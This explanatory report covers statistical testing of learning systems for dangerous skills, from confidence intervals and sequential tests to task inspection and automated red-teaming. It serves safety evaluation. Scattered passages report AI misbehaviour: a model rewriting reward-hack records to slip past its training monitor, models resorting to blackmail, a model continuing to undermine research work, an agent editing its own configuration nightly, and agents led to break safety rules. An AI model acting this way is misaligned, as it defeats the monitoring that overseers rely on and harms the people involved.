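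The institute gives no margin of error for this result, but the exact 95% binomial interval runs from 6.7% to 65.2%. If the true success rate were 6.7%, three or more successes in ten would happen only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 65.2%, three or fewer would be equally rare. The result is therefore compatible with a model that succeeds once in 15 attempts and with one that succeeds in nearly two out of three.

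Many testers use a simpler formula based on the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve:

estimate ± 1.96 × √(estimate × (1 − estimate) / number of trials)

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that this works badly with fewer than a few hundred trials. In their simulations with 100 trials, intervals that should have contained the true rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. The formula fails completely when every trial has the same result:

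| Method | 0 successes in 10 | 3 successes in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal formula | 0% to 0% | 1.6% to 58.4% |
| Wilson interval | 0% to 27.8% | 10.8% to 60.3% |
| Exact interval | 0% to 30.8% | 6.7% to 65.2% |

If the robot fails all ten trials, the normal formula gives an interval of zero width, which would mean that the robot can never succeed. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, a better approximation, because exact intervals tend to be wider than necessary. For an unsafe skill, the extra width is acceptable because it makes the designers slower to declare the skill absent.

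A month after that evaluation, the institute reported results for a newer checkpoint of the same model in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The newer checkpoint completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, with an exact interval of 26% to 88%. This was double the earlier checkpoint's observed rate, but if the nine successes had been distributed at random among the two checkpoints' 20 attempts, the newer one would have had six or more of them 18% of the time. A second simulated attack, "Cooling Tower", provides better evidence of improvement, because the earlier checkpoint had never completed it and the newer one did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

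Partial progress is informative here, as it was in ExploitBench. Claude Opus 4.6 never finished "The Last Ones", but it completed 16 steps on average, compared with 22 for the first checkpoint of Mythos Preview. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) found that giving robots partial credit can also reduce the number of trials needed to tell two of them apart.

### Learned, not learned or undecided

Three successes in ten would be plenty to show that a skill exceeds a 1% threshold, whereas ten failures would be far too few to show that it doesn't. The designers therefore need a rule with three outcomes:

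- The robot has learned the skill if the 95% lower bound on its success rate is above 1%.
- It has not learned the skill if the 95% upper bound is below 1%.
- Otherwise the result is undecided.

Bhardwaj proposes the same three outcomes for testing software agents after an update. This is how many successes each outcome would take for the robot:

| Trials | Not learned | Undecided | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|
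| 20 | Impossible | 0 or 1 | 2 or more |
| 100 | Impossible | 0 to 3 | 4 or more |
| 299 | 0 | 1 to 6 | 7 or more |
| 1,000 | 0 to 4 | 5 to 15 | 16 or more |

A robot with an undecided result should stay away from people, just like one that has learned the skill. This will sometimes hold back a robot whose success rate is below the threshold. A robot with a true success rate of 0.5% has a 78% chance of succeeding at least once in 299 trials, so it will usually need a longer test.

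The designers have to plan that longer test in advance. One success in 473 trials also puts the upper bound just under 1%. But if they run 299 trials, see one success, and only then decide to continue to 473, a robot with a true success rate of exactly 1% can pass at either point, which raises its chance of passing from 5% to about 7.6%. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) demonstrates the same problem in comparisons between robots, where repeating an ordinary test as results arrived produced more false alarms than the test was supposed to allow.

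### Stopping early

Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, set out a way to check the results after every trial without losing control of the errors. The tester chooses two success rates to compare and keeps a running ratio:

ratio = probability of the results so far at the higher rate / probability of the same results at the lower rate

Suppose the designers compare a success rate of 10% with one of 1% and accept a 5% risk of error in each direction. The likelihood ratio starts at 1. A success is ten times as likely at the higher rate, so each success multiplies the ratio by 10. Each failure multiplies it by 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91. The designers stop and declare the skill present when the ratio reaches 19 (0.95/0.05), or absent when it falls to 1/19.

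If the robot never succeeds, the designers can declare the skill absent after 31 failures. If it succeeds once early on, they need 56 failures in total. Two successes in the first 19 trials are enough to declare the skill present.

The test takes about 40 trials on average for a robot with a 1% success rate and about 24 for one with a 10% rate. A fixed-length test would need 61 trials to keep both error rates below 5%. Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer trials on average at either chosen success rate. Bhardwaj reports 78% fewer trials in experiments with language-model agents, while *Beyond Binary Success* reports savings of 25% to 35% with robots. The savings depend on how far apart the two success rates are and on the length of the test used for comparison.

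The sequential test needs only 31 failures, compared with 299 before, because it only tests whether the robot's results fit a 1% success rate better than a 10% one. After 31 failures, its true rate could still be as high as 9.2%, so the test is a good quick screen but isn't enough to clear the robot for work. To do that, the designers could run a sequential test of 0.1% against 1%, which takes 326 failures without a success. This is slightly more than 299, but the test can end much sooner if the robot has the skill.

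### Trials that share a layout or a cause

The formulas so far assume that trials are independent. Suppose the designers run 300 trials as 30 repeats in each of ten layouts. If the layout completely determines whether the robot can move the barrier, they effectively have ten trials, and ten failures are consistent with a success rate of up to 26%. If results within a layout are slightly alike, with a correlation of 0.1, the 300 trials provide about as much information as 77 independent ones.

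In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommends a formula for language model tests that widens the margin of error when questions come in related groups. On one reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct margin was about three times the ordinary one. Miller also warns against counting repeated answers to the same question as answers to separate questions.

This correction doesn't help when the robot never succeeds. It uses the variation among results to estimate how alike they are, and 300 failures have no variation, so the calculated margin is zero. The designers have to avoid the problem when they plan the trials.

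How the designers run the trials depends on what they want to know. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes performance on a fixed set of questions from performance on all the similar questions a tester could have asked. The designers can run all 299 trials in one aisle if they care about that particular aisle, but they should generate a new layout for every trial if they care about aisles of that kind.

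The threshold applies to whichever probe the robot does best on, so the robot needs a clean record on every probe. Ten kinds of probe at 299 trials each require 2,990 trials. Using ten probes doesn't require a stricter test on each one, because a robot that is dangerous on any probe would still have to get through that probe's 299 trials by luck.

Training adds another source of variation. All 299 trials may involve one robot, and a second robot trained with the same settings but different random numbers might learn something else. If the designers train five robots and none has the skill, up to 45% of future training runs could still produce a robot that has it. Finding no sign of the skill in one robot therefore doesn't rule it out in the next, so the designers need to test again whenever they retrain.

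Interpreting trials of a task with several steps requires an assumption about what happens after a failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses a published test in which language models had to complete a task in four stages. The testers started the models at the beginning of each stage ten times, and the models failed every time. The paper calculates how many attempts a model could make before its chance of completing the whole task might exceed 1%. The answer is 185 attempts if each failure sends the model back to the start, but only 10 if the model keeps its progress, because it then doesn't need four successes in a row.

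Even these figures are valid only if attempts don't share a hidden cause. Suppose a robot needs two separate pushes to clear an aisle, and each works 1% of the time. The robot will clear the aisle once in 10,000 attempts if the pushes are independent, but once in 100 if both work whenever the floor is wet, which it is 1% of the time.

### Testing many checkpoints

Suppose the designers test 20 checkpoints of a robot that never learns the skill, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

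1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

An unsafe checkpoint can also pass every trial by luck, so designers who pick the checkpoint that looks safest should test it again with new trials.

A common remedy for false alarms is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the allowed error by the number of tests. With 20 checkpoints, each test may raise a false alarm only 0.25% of the time, which keeps the total below 5%. But a stricter test also misses more. This is what happens with 100 trials per checkpoint:

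| False alarms allowed per test | Successes needed for an alarm | Chance of detecting a robot with a 5% success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 | 74% |
| 0.25% | 6 | 38% |

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) warns against overly strict corrections in small tests, particularly when the comparisons share test items. *AnyRank* (2026) calls Bonferroni corrections inefficient for ranking robots. Each checkpoint also has nearly the same training as the one before it, so the correction is probably stricter than it needs to be.

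For an unsafe skill, it makes more sense to tolerate false alarms at first and check each one. The designers could leave the first test at the 5% level and run 299 new trials whenever it raises an alarm. The second test would confirm the skill in a robot with a 5% success rate about 99% of the time, so the two tests together would still detect almost 74% of such robots, and few false alarms would remain. The check would require extra trials and a few days without the robot.

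### How often to test

A learner can acquire a skill between two checkpoints. In OpenAI's hide-and-seek game, one new strategy appeared about 10 million episodes after the previous one, and the next appeared another 270 million episodes later, so no fixed checkpoint schedule would have suited both. A model's abilities can also change noticeably without a new release, as they did in the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview.

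With a limited number of trials, the designers have to choose between frequent small tests and occasional large ones. Suppose they can afford 3,000:

| Schedule | Chance that one test of a robot with this success rate includes a success: 1% | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 checkpoints, 30 trials each | 26% | 96% | Almost 100% |
| 10 checkpoints, 300 trials each | 95% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

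The small tests would catch a sudden jump to 10% or more ten times sooner, but could easily miss a robot just above the threshold. It therefore makes sense to run a quick sequential test at every checkpoint during training, and the full 299 trials only on checkpoints the company intends to use. If the quick test raises an alarm, the designers can test copies saved between the last two checkpoints to find when the skill appeared.

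The designers could also combine evidence from several checkpoints, but they should not just add up all the results. A robot that failed 1,000 times before learning the skill would need many successes to outweigh those failures. Factories solve a similar problem with a method called CUSUM, which keeps a running score but never lets it fall below its starting point. In the sequential test, the designers would reset the ratio to 1 whenever it fell below 1, so that a few successes close together would raise an alarm however long the robot had failed before. A false alarm is certain if testing continues for long enough, so the designers would need a limit higher than 19.

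### What current guidance asks for

Many published tests include no statistics at all. Arawjo cites a review of more than 400 papers introducing AI benchmarks, of which only 16% reported any. Official guidance now asks for more. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), written for independent testers by a group of ten members including the UK, the US and the EU, recommends that they:

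- run several trials of each test item
- use a power analysis, which calculates how large a test must be to detect an effect of a given size
- report a margin of error with every result
- adjust prompts and settings on different items from those used for the final score.

The document also recommends, as best practice, writing down the experiments before collecting any data. It doesn't specify which kind of interval to use, and it leaves the interpretation of results and most issues specific to AI agents to other publications. Researchers disagree about intervals. Miller recommends the normal formula, with a correction for related questions, while Bowyer and colleagues accept it only for large tests. Arawjo's software doesn't calculate statistics for fewer than 15 items. For a robot that succeeds rarely or never, Bowyer and colleagues have the better case, because the normal formula produces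 its narrowest intervals when the data are least informative.

Company reports often leave out what a reader would need to apply any of these methods. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined selected results of zero or nearly zero from leading developers. OpenAI's came from repeated attempts at one task. Anthropic counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each, and Google counted a challenge as solved if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded. None of these counts can be used directly as the number of independent trials in the rule of three. Some reports gave a percentage without the number of trials, so a reader can't tell whether "0%" means no successes or a small percentage rounded down.

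## How can task inspection and probing be used together?

After 299 clean trials on every probe, the warehouse designers can be fairly sure that their robot rarely moves a barrier. They still don't know whether it can push open a fire door or knock over a ladder with someone on it, because they never tested for either. The main objection to probing is that it finds only the skills that someone thought to test. Inspecting the training tasks can suggest what else to test and help explain where a skill came from once a probe has found it.

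### Problems that tests miss

Anthropic reports that the most concerning cases of reckless behaviour by early versions of Claude Mythos Preview came from staff using the model for complex work inside the company, "not our evaluation suite". Despite its screening and monitoring, Anthropic did not realise how risky the model was when it first let staff use it. It now thinks an important cause was that the training had not covered enough situations of this kind.

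Watching a model do real work helps because the model can't dismiss the situation as a test. However, Anthropic notes that ordinary work is less varied and less hostile than a good set of tests, so it may not reveal what the model does in strange or extreme situations. It can also reveal a problem too late, and some outside customers also had access to the early versions. The warehouse designers could reduce the risk of finding a problem too late by having the robot do a month of ordinary work in a building with no people.

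Outside testers can help because they think of different tests. Andon Labs told an early version of Mythos Preview to maximise profit in a simulated business contest and found it substantially more aggressive than two earlier Claude models. Another partner gave it an AI research project in which earlier steps had undermined the work in small ways. The model was more than twice as likely as Claude Opus 4.6 to continue undermining the work.

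The designers could estimate how much their testers miss by having a colleague secretly train a copy of the robot in an unexpected skill and seeing whether the testers find it. Anthropic has run four exercises like this, using models it trained to misbehave. The estimate would cover only the kinds of skill that the colleague can think of, but these may include some that the testers would not think of.

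### METR's difficulty with harder tests

Testers who know which skill to look for may still struggle to build a hard enough test. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues described this problem for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026). Public models now usually match or beat the skilled people METR has tested on coding and optimisation tasks. Once a model does better than everyone in the comparison group, comparing it with them no longer shows how much it is improving.

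METR responded by adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The open-ended tasks are hard to score because a program can check whether code works, but not whether a research direction is promising. In one task, models had to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

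Long tasks cause problems even when a program can score them. Cotra (2026) explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR had few very long tasks and often had to guess how long a person would need for them. The leading models also passed nearly every task. METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, found in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that a consistent error in the human times could move a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would turn 12 hours into about 5 or 28. The estimated pace of improvement was much more reliable, changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

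A test score can also overstate how useful a model is. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its tasks are "cleaner" than most real work, and that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic checks score it. Testers may therefore know that a model has passed their hardest probe for a dangerous skill without knowing how much more it could do or how well it would perform outside the test.

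### Searching for failures automatically

People can't imagine every useful probe, so one option is to have a program search for new ones. In *OpenART Arena*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 10,513 scenarios for software agents, covering 50 kinds of work. Each scenario has a harmless task, a simulated workplace of files and tools, and safety rules that the agent can't see. A search program changes something in the workplace while keeping the task and safety rules fixed, runs the agent, and uses the score to choose its next change.

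Chen and colleagues tried this on 75 combinations of agent software and language model. The search led the agent to break the safety rules in 85.0% of cases. The rate ranged from 59.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 94.7% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. A failure counted only if both a fixed program and an AI judge confirmed it. Because the search was persistent and learned from its results, these figures don't estimate how often agents break rules in ordinary work.

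Changing the workplace mattered most in complicated scenarios. A search that could change only the agent's instructions did 1.8 to 2.7 percentage points worse in the simplest scenarios and 17.2 to 17.6 points worse in the most complex ones. After first using the altered material, the agent took a median of 37 more actions before it did something unsafe. In three-quarters of cases it took at least 20, so a short probe would have missed most of these failures.

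The warehouse designers could use the same method to vary the shelves, boxes and starting positions while keeping the rule against moving barriers. The search might find a layout in which the robot pushes a barrier with a box, a case nobody had thought to test. But it would detect only the kinds of harm that people had already listed, so it would miss the robot opening a fire door unless someone had written a rule about fire doors. Chen and colleagues' results are also better evidence of propensity than of skill, since the agents could already use their tools and the search only had to lead the agents to misuse them.

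A program could also invent the tasks. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) describes a system that repeatedly asks a language model for a new family of tasks that is "interestingly different" from earlier ones and explores other abilities. In principle, this could uncover a skill that nobody had named. Someone would still have to notice that the skill was dangerous, and would probably have to discard many poor tests first. METR's staff found no useful tests among those that models designed for them, though they were not looking specifically for probes of dangerous skills.

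### What inspection adds

The designers can use the training record to list possible probes. Suppose the robot has practised 12 kinds of movement and the simulator contains 40 kinds of object. For each of the 480 pairs, the designers can ask whether anyone could get hurt if the robot made that movement against that object. Pushing a fire door and pushing a ladder would be on the list, even if no training task involved either.

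This works less well for skills that take several steps. There are 480³, or about 110 million, possible sequences of three such pairs, far too many to read through. The designers probably wouldn't have found anything like box surfing this way. An automatic search is better suited to long sequences, and the designers can use the list of pairs to decide which safety rules to give it.

Inspection can also start before training, when a faulty task is easy to fix. For language models, this can avoid a lot of wasted training. Casper and colleagues point out that developers may discover only at the end of a long training run that their data filter failed, and may then have to train the model again from scratch. It makes sense to train a small model on the filtered data first and probe it, though a larger model may learn more from whatever the filter misses.

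Finally, inspection helps to find the cause of a problem. A probe can show that a learner has a skill, but not which tasks produced it. Tracing the cause can be slow. Anthropic took several months to develop a remedy for its models' tendency to resort to blackmail. It believes the models learned this tendency from their initial training text and that later training failed to remove it. It has chosen to leave some other problems alone because it has not yet done enough work on their causes.

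A training record can suggest which tasks taught a learner a skill, but it usually can't confirm that they did. If the robot began to move barriers soon after heavy boxes appeared in its tasks, the boxes may have taught it to, or it may have been getting better at everything. The designers can find out by training new robots without the heavy boxes.

### Retraining to find the cause

*Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, a benchmark from October 2026, shows how this works. Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas trained five simulated four-legged robots to walk over slopes, stairs, trenches and rough ground. They compared 14 ways of choosing the terrain and trained each robot five times with each, for a total of 350 runs.

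One method, which adjusts the terrain to the robots' progress, did best most often. It makes a piece of terrain harder when at least half the attempts on it succeed, and easier when the robots barely get anywhere. Its success might come from this adjustment, or from the easier ground it gives the robots early on. Gilewicz and colleagues therefore included two controls that ignore progress. One uses only easy terrain, at a tenth of full difficulty, and the other uses a random mix of difficulties.

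They tested every robot on random terrain at a quarter of full difficulty, and on held-out terrain such as regular stairs and trenches. These are the success rates for two of the robots, in percent:

| Training terrain | Go1, random | Go1, held out | Barkour, random | Barkour, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, full range | 34.9 | 30.2 | 20.9 | 22.3 |
| Easy only | 61.6 | 38.6 | 59.5 | 28.3 |
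| Random mix of difficulties | 61.2 | 42.5 | 36.4 | 34.2 |
| Adjusted to progress | 62.3 | 45.8 | 60.1 | 42.8 |

On random terrain, adjusting the difficulty improved Go1's score by 27.4 points over the full range, but training on easy terrain alone gave 26.7 of those points. Without this control, readers could easily have credited the adjustment for the gain. Easy training accounted for much less of the gain on held-out terrain, where it gave 8.4 of the 15.6 points for Go1 and 6.0 of the 20.5 for Barkour.

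Some of the remaining gain may not come from the adjustment. The adjusting method kept the same terrain patterns for the whole run and changed only their difficulty, while the controls drew new patterns each time. To isolate the adjustment completely, Gilewicz and colleagues would have needed a control that also kept its patterns.

The answer also varied between robots. On Spot, all 14 methods scored between 14.1% and 17.9% on random terrain. On Go2, in some runs the robot never learned to walk, so comparing two single runs could easily have been misleading. Repeating the training was practical here because most runs took less than an hour on one graphics processor. Developers can't retrain a leading language model ten times to test a suspicion, so they would have to use smaller models or continue from a checkpoint, and the result might not hold for the full model.

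### A combined procedure for the warehouse robot

The warehouse designers can work in a cycle: inspect the tasks, train the robot, probe it, trace any unsafe skill to its source, change the generator, and probe again with fresh tests.

Before training, they check that no task rewards moving a barrier, and use the list of movements and objects to choose their probes. During training, they save the tasks, the results and regular checkpoints. Suppose the finished robot moves the new, heavier barriers in 21 of 300 trials (7%) on one probe, far above their threshold of 1%.

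They go back to the record. Once the robot had mastered light boxes, the generator gave it heavier ones. It also began to set out rows of boxes that the robot had to push all at once. Either could have taught the robot to move a heavy load. The designers train new robots without each kind of task, five robots for each version, and fill the gaps with other tasks so that every robot gets the same amount of training. These are invented results:

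| Tasks removed | Average success with barriers |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| Heavy boxes | 6% |
| Rows of boxes | 7% |
| Both | 0.2% |

Each kind of task is enough to teach the skill without the other, so if the designers had removed only one kind at a time, they might have concluded that neither was responsible. The generator makes this mistake more likely because it responds to the robot, and may produce more rows of boxes when it can't use heavy boxes. So the designers should also inspect the new tasks after each retraining.

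The designers can't remove the boxes, because clearing them is part of the robot's job, so they cap the total weight the robot must push in any task at half the weight of a barrier. They then retrain the robot and check that it still does its ordinary work, since changing one part of training may affect other skills. Next, the colleague who keeps the final probes builds new ones, and the robot has to fail all 299 trials on each. If it still moves barriers, or can no longer do its job, changing the generator wasn't enough, and the designers need to bolt the barriers to the floor.

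Inspection, like a probe, can lose its value through repeated use. Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to rewrite records of known reward hacks to make its training monitor less likely to catch them. After one rewrite, the monitor still detected every hack often enough for it to count as a severe problem. When the model could read the monitor's reasoning and try up to 50 versions, about 40% of the hacks fell below that level. Anthropic considers the 50-version test unrealistically hostile because it doesn't train its models against the monitor. But designers who keep adjusting a task generator until their inspection program stops raising alarms could accidentally produce a similar result. They should have someone review a sample of the new tasks without using that program.

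The two methods differ mainly in what they examine:

| | Task inspection | Probing |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Before and during training | During training, before use and during use |
| Main costs | Detailed records, labelling and human review | Building probes and controls, running trials and replacing used probes |
| Blind spots | Skills that come from transfer, from combinations of harmless tasks or from earlier training | Skills nobody thought to test, and skills the learner has but does not use in the test |
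| What it can prove | Whether the recorded tasks broke a precise rule | That the learner can do something under the tested conditions |
| What it can support but not prove | Which tasks probably taught a skill | That the learner lacks a skill, if it was trying and the trials were numerous |

### Learners that keep changing

If the robot keeps learning at work, a clean test result will gradually go out of date. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a conference paper, that safety in open-ended AI systems is "not a one-time property verified at deployment". They call a system open-ended if it keeps producing things that are new and learnable. "New" means that an observer who stops updating their expectations will find some later results harder to predict, which is a reason to keep adding probes. "Learnable" means that an observer who has seen more of the system's history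 will predict better, which is a reason to keep inspecting the record.

The definition implies that later results will be harder to foresee, not that they will be more harmful. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that fully open-ended systems are not yet in wide use, and rely partly on reported incidents with simpler agents. In one incident, an agent set up a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and people noticed the change in its behaviour only two weeks later. A weekly test might have caught this sooner if it covered the behaviour that changed.

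Continuous testing can be expensive. Bhardwaj estimates that each run of a language model agent costs $5 to $15. At that rate, the full test on ten probes would cost about $15,000 to $45,000, or $0.8 million to $2.3 million a year if the developers ran it weekly. The quick sequential test would cost only about $1,600 to $4,700 a week if the agent never succeeded, so the developers could run it every week and the full test after any large change. They would also have to pay people to write new probes, and that cost is harder to reduce.

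The warehouse designers could more cheaply stop the robot from learning at work. They could collect its experience, train a copy on that experience in the simulator once a month, and test the copy before it replaces the old robot. But a robot with fixed parameters can still change its behaviour if it keeps a memory. The designers could clear the memory every night, though the robot would then have to rediscover each morning which aisles are blocked.
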